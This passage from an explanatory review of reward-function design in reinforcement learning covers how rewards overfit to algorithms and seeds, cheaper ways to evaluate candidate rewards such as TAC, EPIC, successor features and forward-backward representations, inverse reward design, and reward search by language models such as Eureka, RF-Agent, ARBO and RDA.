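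They did retest the top rewards, with 1,000 new runs for each combination. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the reward that had ranked first under a setting beat one of the top three from another setting. The two exceptions both involved the winner at γ = 0.99, as these average scores from Booth and colleagues show:

| Reward that ranked first at | Score at γ = 0.99 | Score at γ = 0.8 | Score at γ = 0.5 |
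|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 98,000 | 107,000 | 101,000 |
| γ = 0.8 | 81,000 | 88,000 | not tested |
| γ = 0.5 | 60,000 | not tested | 99,000 |

The winner at γ = 0.99 gave −0.05 for any hungry step and 0.5 for any other, which is the task metric on a different scale. It clearly beat the supposed winner at γ = 0.8 and did about as well as the winner at γ = 0.5. So some rewards work well at more than one discount factor, even though the rankings as a whole are nearly unrelated. The same reward did less well when the learning rate changed. It was the best at a rate of 0.05, but at 0.25 it scored about 54,000, compared with 77,000 for the winner.

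*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) shows that changing only the random seeds can reverse a ranking of reward functions. An evolutionary search and a random search each tried 120 rewards on small grid tasks with doors and keys, using three seeds per task. A reward's score was the agent's success rate averaged over training. The evolutionary search's three finalists scored 0.68 to 0.71, and the random search's three scored 0.51 to 0.61. With ten new seeds per task, the evolutionary finalists all fell to between 0.50 and 0.60, while the random finalists all rose to between 0.62 and 0.63.

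### Unfair comparisons

Researchers often compare algorithms by training them all on the same reward. If someone tuned that reward with DDQN and arrived at the one above, DDQN would appear about nine times as good as A2C, and much of that lead could come from the tuning. Knox and colleagues had already warned that such comparisons tend to favour the algorithm used during trial and error. They suspected that the length of training matters too, because designers usually train longer with the final reward than with the candidates. In the Gran Turismo search, training with each candidate was a fifth as long as the final training.

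Ablation studies, in which researchers remove one part of a system and check whether performance drops, have the same weakness. Booth and colleagues point out that a drop may only show that the reward was fitted to the full system. Suppose a designer tunes a reward while the algorithm includes a bonus for exploring. The reward then doesn't need to encourage exploration itself, so the agent may stop exploring and fail when the bonus is removed. If the designer had tuned the reward without the bonus, they might have found one with small penalties that worked just as well.

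Knox and colleagues accept only two reasons for changing a reward after watching a trained agent. The first is that the designer has learned something from the agent's behaviour about what to measure. For example, if a car arrives on time but brakes so hard that passengers feel sick, the reward should include comfort. The second is to tune a shaping term that the designer keeps separate from the task reward, since shaping helps the agent learn the task but doesn't define it. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining two rewards, one to specify the task and one as a hyperparameter that helps the algorithm learn.

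A fair comparison would then judge every algorithm by the task reward and tune the shaping for each one with the same number of runs. With eight candidate rewards and ten seeds each, this tuning takes 80 runs for one algorithm and 320 for four.

### What to tune first

Automated methods usually choose the reward first and then tune the other settings, such as the shape of the neural network. Booth and colleagues suggest that tuning everything together may work better. The best reward for the old settings may not suit the new ones, and tuning the settings before the reward would have the same problem. For example, Nguyen and colleagues studied an evolutionary-search task in which subtracting a constant from every reward changed which γ worked best.

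*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes et al., 2024) mapped how the best reward weights depend on PPO's hyperparameters in a simulated lunar lander task. Each map covered 100 values of one hyperparameter and 100 values of one reward weight, with ten seeds per combination, for a total of 100,000 training runs. The best weight for distance to the landing pad changed a lot with the hyperparameters, the best weight for speed changed less, and the best weight for tilting hardly changed. A designer may therefore be able to fix some weights early, but would need a test like this to know which ones.

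They then compared tuning only the reward weights, only the hyperparameters, or both, with the same training budget each time. That budget was equivalent to 133 full runs for PPO and 80 for SAC, another actor-critic algorithm. On the two hardest tasks, the median scores were:

| Task | No tuning | Reward only | Hyperparameters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walking humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
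| walking humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| robot arm wiping a table, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

On two easier tasks, tuning both generally brought no clear gain over the best single option. Joint tuning makes sense for a designer who wants one good policy, but it doesn't prevent overfitting, because it deliberately fits the reward to the algorithm. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also treats the learning algorithm as an input to reward design. A reward designed for a particular algorithm is a poor basis for comparing algorithms.

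### Evidence from other tasks

Booth and colleagues tested only one small gridworld. Their score also added up performance over the whole of training, which favors fast learning, so two rewards that lead to equally good final policies can get very different scores. Rankings based on the final policies might agree better. No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, but several later experiments are relevant.

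The closest study is *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026), in which agents choose what kind of change to try next when improving a delivery route. For the deep learning methods, neither of two rewards was consistently better. On one routing problem, DDQN did about as well as most other algorithms with a reward for rapid improvement, but was the worst with the other reward. PPO's results varied less. The paper attributes this to DDQN choosing actions directly by its learned values, while PPO uses them only to guide the training of its policy. That might also explain why PPO and A2C agreed best in the gridworld. However, two simple bandit methods always did at least as well with the same one of the two rewards as with the other, so rankings of rewards can carry over between similar algorithms.

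In some tasks, the choice of reward hardly matters. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several rewards for PPO agents that control a simulated power grid and found very little difference in final performance, but it did not repeat the comparison with other algorithms.

Metoyer changed the environment instead and used the same version of PPO throughout. The reward from the evolutionary search raised the average success rate on a new task from 0.004 with the task reward alone to 0.46, although only 4 of 20 agents learned to solve the task reliably. All 20 did with a hand-designed reward that singled out the right key and door. When Metoyer added an action that let the agent collect the evolved reward without doing anything useful, the success rate on one of the original tasks fell from 0.83 to 0.14. The search had never included such an action, so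 it could not have selected against rewards that allowed this exploit.

Metoyer also cites contrary evidence from Zheng and colleagues, who found that rewards learned over many agent lifetimes also helped other kinds of agents. This fits the definition of overfitting, since a reward chosen for its average performance over many contexts is less likely to depend on one of them. However, every added context requires more training. The problem also extends to the design of automated reward search. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that most of 30 design choices had no consistent benefit across methods and tasks.

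## Judging or changing a reward with less training

Few designers can train an agent several times for every candidate reward. They can reduce training by scoring rewards on trajectories they already have, training on each candidate for less time, or preparing policies in advance for many possible rewards.

### Scoring a reward on stored trajectories

People who can't say how many points a crash should cost can usually say which of two drives was better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns such judgements into a score for reward functions, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person compares pairs of trajectories, the reward function ranks the same pairs by discounted return, and a version of Kendall's rank correlation measures how well the two agree:

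TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement.

In the paper's example, a car's return is 10 if it completes its trip, 0 if it stays parked and −50 if it crashes. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, which has an expected return of 4. Under this reward, the gamble ranks above staying parked, but most people would prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

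The score can also expose the faulty bonus at the fork. Suppose a person ranks four trajectories from best to worst: the long route with the prize, the short route, the long route without the prize, and standing on the tile forever. The returns and scores are then:

| Reward | Long, prize | Short | Long, no prize | On the tile forever | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no bonus, γ = 0.9 | 3.645 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
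| bonus of 0.5, γ = 0.9 | 4.095 | 1 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0 |
| bonus of 0.5, γ = 0.6 | 1.38 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

At γ = 0.9, the bonus lowers the score from 0.91 to 0, which the designer can calculate without training an agent. Potential-based shaping would not change the score, provided the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of start states, because it would shift their expected returns by the same amount.

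The score can only reflect behaviour in the stored trajectories. Without the trajectory that stays on the tile, the bonus would score a perfect 1 at γ = 0.9, even though the best policy under it never leaves the tile. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* warns about this and recommends a varied set of trajectories, for example from agents partly trained with different rewards. That takes some training, but the designer can reuse the trajectories for every candidate reward. In the Hungry Thirsty gridworld, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. A robot with many joints can misbehave in far more ways than an agent on 16 squares, so it would probably need a larger set of trajectories.

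Comparing single trajectories also ignores how likely each one is. At γ = 0.6 without the bonus, the long route returns 1.08 with the prize and the short route returns 1, so the score is still 0.91. But the long route yields the prize only 80% of the time, so its expected return is 0.864, and the best policy takes the short route. To catch this, the person would have to compare the short route with an 80% chance of the prize on the long route. Even a reward with a perfect score may be too sparse for an algorithm to learn from.

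### Two studies of eleven people

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested the score with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning. They chose between pairs of rewards for a 4 × 4 version of Hungry Thirsty, all written by people in Booth and colleagues' study. Participants could watch 12 trajectories ranked by a supposed expert, and tried to pick the reward that fitted the ranking better. A choice was correct if agents trained with the chosen reward did better on the task metric than agents trained with the other.

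Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw each reward's TAC, and 95% when they saw the TAC and a plot of the rankings. With the rewards alone, more than half of them did no better than guessing. With the TAC, they rated the work as less demanding and took about half as long, but the difference in time was not statistically significant, and the measured time excluded producing the ranking.

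A participant who sees two scores can pick the higher one, so the 93% mostly reflects how well TAC predicted performance on these pairs. The researchers also generated the ranking from the task metric, which made it more reliable than a ranking from a real expert, who would make mistakes.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a landing simulation, to match an expert's preferences. One of the researchers played the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, of which participants saw 15. After every change of weights, all participants saw the new returns for both trajectories in each pair, and six also saw the TAC.

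The researchers then trained agents with each participant's final reward, using five seeds, and measured how often the lander touched down on the target pad. The success rate averaged 0.63 for the six people with the score and 0.20 for the five without it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test), but the standard errors were large, at 0.18 and 0.20. In the group without the score, one person's reward must have worked nearly every time and the other four almost never, because five success rates between 0 and 1 can't otherwise have both an average and a standard error of 0.20. One more good reward in that group would have raised its average to about 0.4, so the study provides little information about the size of the effect.

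Participants with the score changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it, so the score didn't save much tuning. However, participants with the score reported a workload about 30% lower. Both groups worked with stored trajectories, so they didn't need a training run after every change.

### When the true reward is known

EPIC, a method from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), measures the distance between two reward functions, also without training a policy. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes its two steps. EPIC first converts both rewards to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the converted rewards over a set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 if the original rewards differ only by shaping, a positive scale factor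 or a constant. But adding a constant can change the best policy when episodes end, as the step penalty did at the fork.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that the EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much return a designer can lose by using the best policy for one when the other is the true reward. In its experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would do, even in new environments. But measuring this distance requires knowing the true reward, whereas TAC requires only a person's preferences. A designer can use EPIC to test a reward-learning method on a benchmark, or to check a modified version of a reward they already trust, but not to find out whether the original reward was right.

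Two rewards can also look different under EPIC because of transitions that never happen in the environment. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), the standard form of EPIC requires reward values for transitions outside the data on which a learned reward was trained, where those values are inaccurate.

### Dropping duplicates before training

Some candidate reward functions aren't worth training an agent on because they repeat others. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes URDP, a method that prompts a language model for several reward functions and compares their components. A term gets a low uncertainty score if nearly every function has a similar one, as might happen with distance to the goal, and a high score if it appears in only one function. URDP then discards functions that have the same components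 as another, without running a simulation.

URDP chooses the weights of a reward's components by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next weights to try. Each trial still needs a training run. URDP tries fewer weights for rewards made of common components and more for unusual ones.

Across 35 simulated robot tasks, URDP needed 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model writes rewards and revises them based on the results. The figure was 33% on one group of tasks, 58% on another and 72% on a set of two-handed tasks. These reductions come from the whole method, including the separate tuning of weights. Without the screening step, URDP needed more runs to produce rewards of similar quality.

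Agreement between samples shows only that the language model keeps proposing the same idea, which may be a bad one. Rare components can also be useful. Removing the most uncertain components from a reward for a simulated robot hand made the trained policy worse. URDP therefore has good reason to discard only duplicates and to give unusual candidates more training.

### Starting from an earlier policy

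When a designer changes one term of a walking reward, the robot usually doesn't need to learn to stand up again. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, therefore start each new candidate from the best policy so far. Copying it exactly can backfire, because a network that has finished learning one task may adapt slowly to another. Their method, ROSKA, mixes the old policy's parameters with random ones:

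θ = α × θ_old + (1 − α) × θ_random

With α = 0, training starts from scratch, and with α = 1 it starts from an exact copy. They compared fixed mixtures with an automatic search for α on three simulated robots, scoring each by the task's own sparse reward:

| Share of the old policy (α) | Four-legged robot | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
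| 1 | 11.1 | 6.2 | 21.6 |
| chosen by search | 12.1 | 9.1 | 24.3 |

An exact copy more than doubled the score for the robot hand. For the humanoid, it did worse on average than a fresh start, and its results varied widely. No single mixture was best for all three robots.

Searching for α uses up much of the training that a warm start saves. For each new reward, ROSKA tries 12 mixtures for 200 epochs each and then trains the best one for another 300, so almost 90% of the 2,700 epochs go into finding the mixture. ROSKA got its best results with 89% as much experience as Eureka. With only 56% as much, it matched Eureka on the humanoid and did slightly better on the four-legged robot and clearly better on the hand.

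A warm start also changes what the score measures, because a reward that works well on a robot that can already walk may be useless for teaching one to walk. Huang and colleagues accept this because they want a good policy and see no need for a single reward that works throughout training. But their final policy depends on the whole series of rewards, so someone who retrains from scratch with only the last one may not get the same behaviour.

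### Sharing training time among candidates

Many searches train a policy on every candidate reward for the same length of time, however badly it is doing. The system that Li and colleagues described in September 2026 still does this. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the choice of which candidate to train as a bandit problem. It keeps a separate policy for each candidate, trains one for about a hundredth of a full run, measures it on the task reward, and then decides which to train next.

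Their best rule for this decision keeps the candidates' total estimated shortfalls roughly equal, where a shortfall is the gap between a policy's score and the best possible score. If one candidate falls short by 0.5 per turn and another by 0.1, the second gets about five turns for each turn of the first. A weak candidate therefore soon gets little training.

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated robot tasks, with 4, 8 or 16 candidate reward functions at a time and budgets equal to 5, 10 or 15 full training runs. At the largest budget, its policies earned 56% more task reward on average than those from a search that trained every candidate equally. On some tasks, the equal-training search needed up to eight GPUs to match human-designed rewards as quickly as ORSO did with one. Even simple rules, such as usually training the best candidate so far and occasionally picking another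 at random, did much better than equal training.

Reducing training matters most when there are many candidate rewards. With 96 rewards and a budget of 15 runs, equal training would give each reward only 16% of a run. In a test of this size with a four-legged robot, ORSO's best rule still found an effective reward. Rules that committed to the rewards that did best early on did not, on average, beat the human-designed reward.

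Early results can be misleading in any such method. A robot may quickly learn to shuffle forwards under one reward and then stop improving, while under another it learns to balance first and overtakes later by running. ORSO's theoretical guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that the best candidate's cumulative score is at least as high as every other candidate's after any equal amount of training. A good reward can also get less training because of an unlucky seed, since each candidate has only one policy.

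ORSO also needs a task reward that a program can calculate after every turn. Some goals are hard to express as a number, and Zhang and colleagues give the example of making a four-legged robot walk with a "nice" gait.

### Successor features

Because J is linear in the reward for a fixed policy, a designer can rescore a stored policy without retraining it. Successor features store what this calculation needs. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start by writing the reward as a weighted sum of d features of each step:

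r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

Substituting this into the definition of the Q-value and moving the weights outside the average gives

Q^π(s, a) = E[Σ γ^t r_t] = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + … + w_dψ_d

where ψᵢ is the expected discounted sum of feature φᵢ when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. These sums are the successor features. They obey a Bellman equation with φᵢ in place of the reward, so ordinary algorithms can learn them. They don't depend on the weights, so a designer who changes only the weights doesn't have to learn them again.

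At the fork with γ = 0.9, let the features be taking the short route, winning the prize and ending a step on the tile. The successor features of three policies, counted from the fork, are:

| Policy | Short route | Prize | Steps that end on the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| always short | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| long route, finishing | 0 | 0.5832 | 0.9 |
| long route, staying on the tile | 0 | 0 | 9 |

With weights of 1, 5 and 0, the policies are worth 1, 2.916 and 0. Raising the last weight to 0.5 changes these values to 1, 3.37 and 4.5.

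This only ranks policies that somebody has already trained. To do better, Barreto and colleagues use generalised policy improvement, in which the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value under any stored policy:

π(s) = argmax over a of [max over i of Q^{πᵢ}(s, a)]

Suppose the designer has stored only the two policies that finish. On the tile, with the bonus of 0.5, continuing to the finish is worth 3.6. Standing still for one step and then finishing is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.74, so the agent stands still. It faces the same choice at the next step, so it stays forever. The designer discovers the flaw without more training, even though neither stored policy ever stood still. But this works only if the successor features for standing still are accurate, so the data used to learn them must include that action.

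Barreto and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as good as every stored one if the stored Q-values are exact. If the Q-values have errors of up to ε, the new policy can be worse than a stored one by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1, this bound is 2 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.99.

The new policy may still be far from the best one. For example, if the only stored policy that takes the long route always leaves it at the first stop, the agent still takes the short route at the fork. The method also works only for rewards that the chosen features can express. To add a new term, such as a penalty for noise, a designer first has to learn its successor features.

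### Preparing for almost any reward

Forward-backward representations remove the need to choose features by hand. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) explains them using the successor measure M(s, a, s′). This is roughly the expected discounted number of future visits to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If the reward depends only on the state reached, the Q-value of taking a in s is the sum, over all states s′, of M(s, a, s′) times the reward for reaching s′.

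A table of M would be far too big for a robot, so the method trains two neural networks, F and B, each of which outputs d numbers. It approximates M(s, a, s′) by the dot product F(s, a) · B(s′), weighted by how common s′ is in the data. The Q-value is then approximately

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a) · z, where z = E[B(s′)r(s′)]

and the average runs over states in the data. The vector z condenses the whole reward function into d numbers.

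The best policy depends on the reward, so F also takes z as an input. The algorithm trains without a reward function by sampling many values of z and learning, for each one, a policy that picks actions with a high F(s, a, z) · z. When a designer later writes a reward function, a program evaluates it on sampled states, averages the products B(s′)r(s′) to get z, and runs the corresponding policy.

Tirinzoni and colleagues used this method to train Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated humanoid with 23 actuated body parts. They also used recordings of human movement to steer its policies towards human-like behaviour. Meta Motivo can imitate a movement, reach a pose or follow a new reward function without further training. They report that it is competitive with methods trained for specific tasks and better than other methods that prepare policies without a reward. *BFM-Zero* (2025) builds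 on the same algorithm for humanoid control.

These policies can still fall well short of the best one for a particular reward. The method would find the best policy for any reward if d were unlimited and the data covered every state. A finite d leaves out some detail, and with poor data the method may learn only a few policies, none of them useful for the task. *Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (Azad, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the Q-value error that grows with the error in M and with 1/(1 − γ). It also reports that larger networks did not reliably help and sometimes did worse, because they were fitting fine details that are hard to predict. Making the agent repeat each action for several steps smoothed out these details and improved results, but made control coarser.

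*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) shows how far such policies can fall short of achievable performance. For a simulated cheetah on tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, an ordinary forward-backward policy scored 926 for walking backwards but only 125 for running forwards. The paper's correction raised these scores to 957 and 190. A designer who judged the running reward by the uncorrected policy might reject a reward that works well with ordinary training. A prepared policy is therefore better for a quick look at what a reward encourages than for a final judgment, and the initial training is worthwhile only if the designer wants to try many rewards in the same environment.

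### Learning the reward from comparisons

A designer who has collected comparisons of trajectories can also let a program choose the reward. The usual method assumes that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 with probability

e^{G₁} / (e^{G₁} + e^{G₂})

where G₁ and G₂ are their returns under the reward being learned. It then adjusts the reward to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising a measure called cross-entropy.

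Muslimani and colleagues propose to maximise the alignment score instead. TAC itself changes only when a pair switches order, so it has no useful gradient. They replace it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC, which is the average over all pairs of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here y is 1 if the person preferred trajectory 1 and −1 otherwise. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α controls how steeply. As α grows, the average approaches TAC.

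The two methods treat badly misranked pairs differently. If the reward puts a pair in the wrong order by 3 points, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the difference in returns is about 0.95. With α = 1, Soft-TAC's gradient is about 0.01, so the pair has almost no effect on the reward. This helps if the person made a mistake or judged by something that the reward's features don't capture. But Soft-TAC may also be slow to correct a pair when the reward is wrong. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large α, wrong labels don't change the best reward as long as each label is more likely right than wrong. The proof assumes that some available reward fits all the correct labels.

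With the 148 comparisons from the Lunar Lander study, agents trained on rewards learned with Soft-TAC had a success rate of 0.70, against 0.50 with cross-entropy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agents trained on the task's standard reward had a success rate of 1.00. Learned rewards fell further short of the true reward in Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot, where a neural network had to learn the reward without hand-chosen features. Agents scored about 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with cross-entropy, but 2,540 with the true reward, even though the researchers derived an average of about 5,700 comparisons per person from ratings.

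Soft-TAC had a clearer advantage in Gran Turismo. The researchers compared 1,429 pairs of solo drives by lap time and used the comparisons to learn the weight on progress along the track, leaving the other weights fixed. Cross-entropy produced a weight of 0.5 and an average lap time of 277.7 seconds, while Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7.0 and an average of 270.7 seconds. The default weight of 1.0 gave an average of 276.0 seconds. Some pairs didn't fit the reward model, and under cross-entropy their large gradients cancelled out those of the pairs that did.

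The researchers used another 118 comparisons to learn rewards for aggressive and timid driving. The aggressive agents collided and left the track more often than agents with the default reward, but they did not finish in significantly better positions. The researchers had to train new agents with each reward to find this out.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design starts from a reward that someone has already written, but assumes that it may be wrong outside the situations the designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses as its main example an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training environment contains only grass, dirt and the target, so the reward includes no penalty for lava. When the robot later meets lava, it goes straight through if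 it follows the reward literally.

Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in the training environment is good by the true reward:

P(written | true) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of that behaviour)

A larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward. If the training environment has no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour there, so the robot can't tell from the written reward which is the true one. If it plans cautiously, it therefore goes round lava.

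The same reasoning would fix the tile bonus. Suppose the designer wrote it for an environment where the agent can only move forwards. At γ = 0.9, the agent then takes the long route and finishes whether or not the reward includes the bonus. Later the agent gains the ability to stand still. Staying on the tile is worth 5 if the bonus reflects what the designer wants and 0 if it doesn't. Going on is worth 3.6 in either case, so an agent that guards against the worst case goes on.

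In experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach did much better than following the written reward literally. It also worked when the designer had never defined a feature for lava and the robot had only raw observations. But a robot this cautious would also avoid harmless things that were missing from training, such as a new kind of paving.

With this method, the designer doesn't have to foresee every situation, but it takes more computation. Calculating the probabilities exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible written reward, to find the behaviour it produces in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the probabilities by using a sample of rewards, or by treating the behaviour from the written reward as an expert's demonstration. The robot then has to plan again in the new environment.

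*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) uses the same kind of uncertainty while the designer is still working on the reward. Its system proposes environments where the current reward might fail, and the designer provides a reward that works in those environments. In tests with robotics experts and simulated designers, the system found harder cases and sped up the design process.

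## Reward search by language models

Since 2023, researchers have built many systems in which a language model, rather than a person, designs the reward function by trial and error. Most of these systems repeat the same steps. The language model writes several reward functions as short programs, and a learning algorithm trains a policy with each. A program or another model then scores the policies, and the language model revises the reward function whose policy scored highest.

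### Eureka

Earlier automatic searches mostly adjusted the numbers in a reward template that a person had written. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had the language model GPT-4 write the whole reward function as code. GPT-4 received a short description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define the states and actions, and wrote 16 reward functions, each made up of named components. After training a policy with each one, Eureka picked the reward function whose policy did best on the task metric and gave it back to GPT-4, with a record of how the task metric and each component had changed during training. If a component hardly changes, for example, the agent isn't learning to improve it, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace it.

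For example, the first version of a reward for a robot hand that turns an object added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand received more reward for keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced this term with exp(−10 × distance), which is largest when a finger touches the object. Other revisions changed a constant from 20 to 30 and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

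Eureka ran five searches of five rounds each per task, producing up to 400 policies for each task. On 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, its rewards matched or beat those of the experts who had designed the tasks in 24 cases (83%), with an average improvement of 52%. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which worked against Eureka, but Eureka had hundreds of training runs in which to search directly for a high score on the task metric.

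Two rounds of 16 rewards, with revision between them, gave better results than a single round of 32. When GPT-4 saw only the task metric, without the record of the reward components, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

### One round of the loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, reimplements 14 of these methods in one software package, BIRD. It includes a log of one round of Eureka on the button-pressing task mentioned earlier. Training for a million steps on each of eight rewards gave success rates from 0% to 89%.

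The language model first wrote eight reward functions from the environment's source code and a description of the task, without access to the benchmark's own reward. BIRD checked that each function ran for one step and returned a finite number, and all eight passed. PPO then trained a policy with each reward function for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst never pressed it.

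Eureka kept only the best of the eight rewards, and the language model revised it for the next round. Seven million of the eight million training steps were therefore used on rewards that the search dropped. Those runs helped identify the best reward, but they gave the language model no information about why the other seven had failed.

### Using more of the history

Several later methods try to get more out of each training run. REvolve keeps a population of rewards and combines parts of good ones. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange the rewards in a tree, where each reward is a revision of the one above it. To decide what to revise next, their program starts at the top and repeatedly takes the branch with the highest

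value + λ × √(2 ln(N + 1)/n)

The value lies between 0 and 1 and reflects the scores of the rewards on that branch. N is the number of visits to the parent and n the number of visits to the branch, so the second term favours branches that the search has visited less often. λ shrinks as the search goes on. If one branch has a value of 0.9 after 18 visits and another has a value of 0.5 after 2, then with λ = 0.4 the totals are about 1.13 and 1.20, and the search tries the less visited branch. With λ = 0.1 they are about 0.96 and 0.67, and it returns to the one with the higher value.

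The full formula also includes the language model's rating of how promising a reward looks, which helps early in a hard task, when every policy scores close to zero. The program then prompts the model for one of five kinds of revision: a change of structure, a change of weights, a combination with high-scoring rewards from elsewhere in the tree, a continuation of the reasoning along the branch, or a deliberately different reward.

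Gao and colleagues compared the methods on seven simulated robot tasks with 80 rewards per search. On their scale, 0 is the result of training on the task metric itself and 1 is the result of the experts' reward:

| Method | With GPT-4o-mini | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| REvolve | 0.67 | 2.03 |
| RF-Agent | 1.70 | 2.68 |

RF-Agent did best with each model. But Eureka with the stronger model beat RF-Agent with the weaker one, so the language model mattered at least as much as the search method.

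Li and colleagues found that tree search still leaves most of its search history unused. They logged a tree search on seven tasks for a pair of robot hands. Of the 684 reward functions it tried, 77% neither improved on the best one so far nor appeared in a later prompt.

Their own method, ARBO, keeps every reward tried so far in a folder, along with its score, the training curves of its components and any error messages. A language-model agent searches these files with ordinary command-line tools, keeps notes on possible causes of failure, and decides what to write next. A separate program does the training and scoring, so the agent can't alter the results. That program also prompts the agent to try new approaches in the first five rounds, and again for up to five rounds whenever 20 rounds pass without progress.

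With 128 rewards per search, ARBO reached an average success rate of 91.8% on ten two-handed tasks. Five earlier methods averaged 70.7%, so ARBO's relative gain was 29.9%. Its relative gain over Eureka, the best of the five at 79.2%, was about 16%. ARBO passed the final scores of all five after 64 rewards, so it needed about half as many training runs.

On a simulated power grid, ARBO's gain over the mean of the earlier methods was 192.8%. This percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on where the scale's zero is set. Here, an immediate blackout scores −100, doing nothing scores 0, and the maximum is 100. The number of four-week scenarios completed without the grid failing is more informative. Of the 16 scenarios, the policy from ARBO's best reward completed more than any other policy, one earlier method completed a few, and the other four completed none. On traffic lights, where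 the agent gets feedback about delays at every step, all the methods ended at nearly the same level.

ARBO uses far more language-model computation than Eureka, with about 177,000 input tokens per reward compared with 3,900. It also needs a capable model, since one without step-by-step reasoning produced almost no improvement. The comparison used one training run per reward, so luck probably contributed to every method's best score.

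RF-Agent averaged 70.7% in this comparison, well below Eureka, although Gao and colleagues had found that RF-Agent did better. The two studies used different language models and different numbers of rewards. Such conflicting results make it hard to say which search is better in general.

*MLREF* builds new rewards from a pool of separate terms that have worked, instead of storing whole rewards. If all the new versions do clearly worse than the best so far, it goes back to the previous pool. The paper reports gains of 25.2% over earlier methods on walking and similar tasks, and 6.6% on handling objects.

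### Judges in place of a task metric

All these searches need a task metric that a program can calculate, and such a metric can leave out much of what the designer wants. In one simulated task, the designer wants a humanoid robot to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. The metric checks only whether the package arrives, and Eureka found a reward under which the robot threw the package instead of pushing it.

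*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the metric with a vision-language model, a language model that can also interpret images. The system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks, seven in this case. After each training run, RDA gives the model videos of the policy, and the model scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score.

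In one round, the robot pushed the package by leaning its chest against it. The model gave the subtask "place both hands on the rear face of the box" a score of 0.5 and noted that the hands made only weak contact. The revised reward multiplied the points for moving the package by the contact of the hand that touched it less, so the robot got no points for progress unless it used both hands.

The robot delivered the package reliably from early in the search, but at first its behaviour matched the instruction poorly, scoring 0.30. By the fifth round the score had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the benchmark's own reward. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 for following instructions and Eureka 0.47, though Eureka succeeded slightly more often. The two methods were much closer on 12 simpler tasks with a robot arm.

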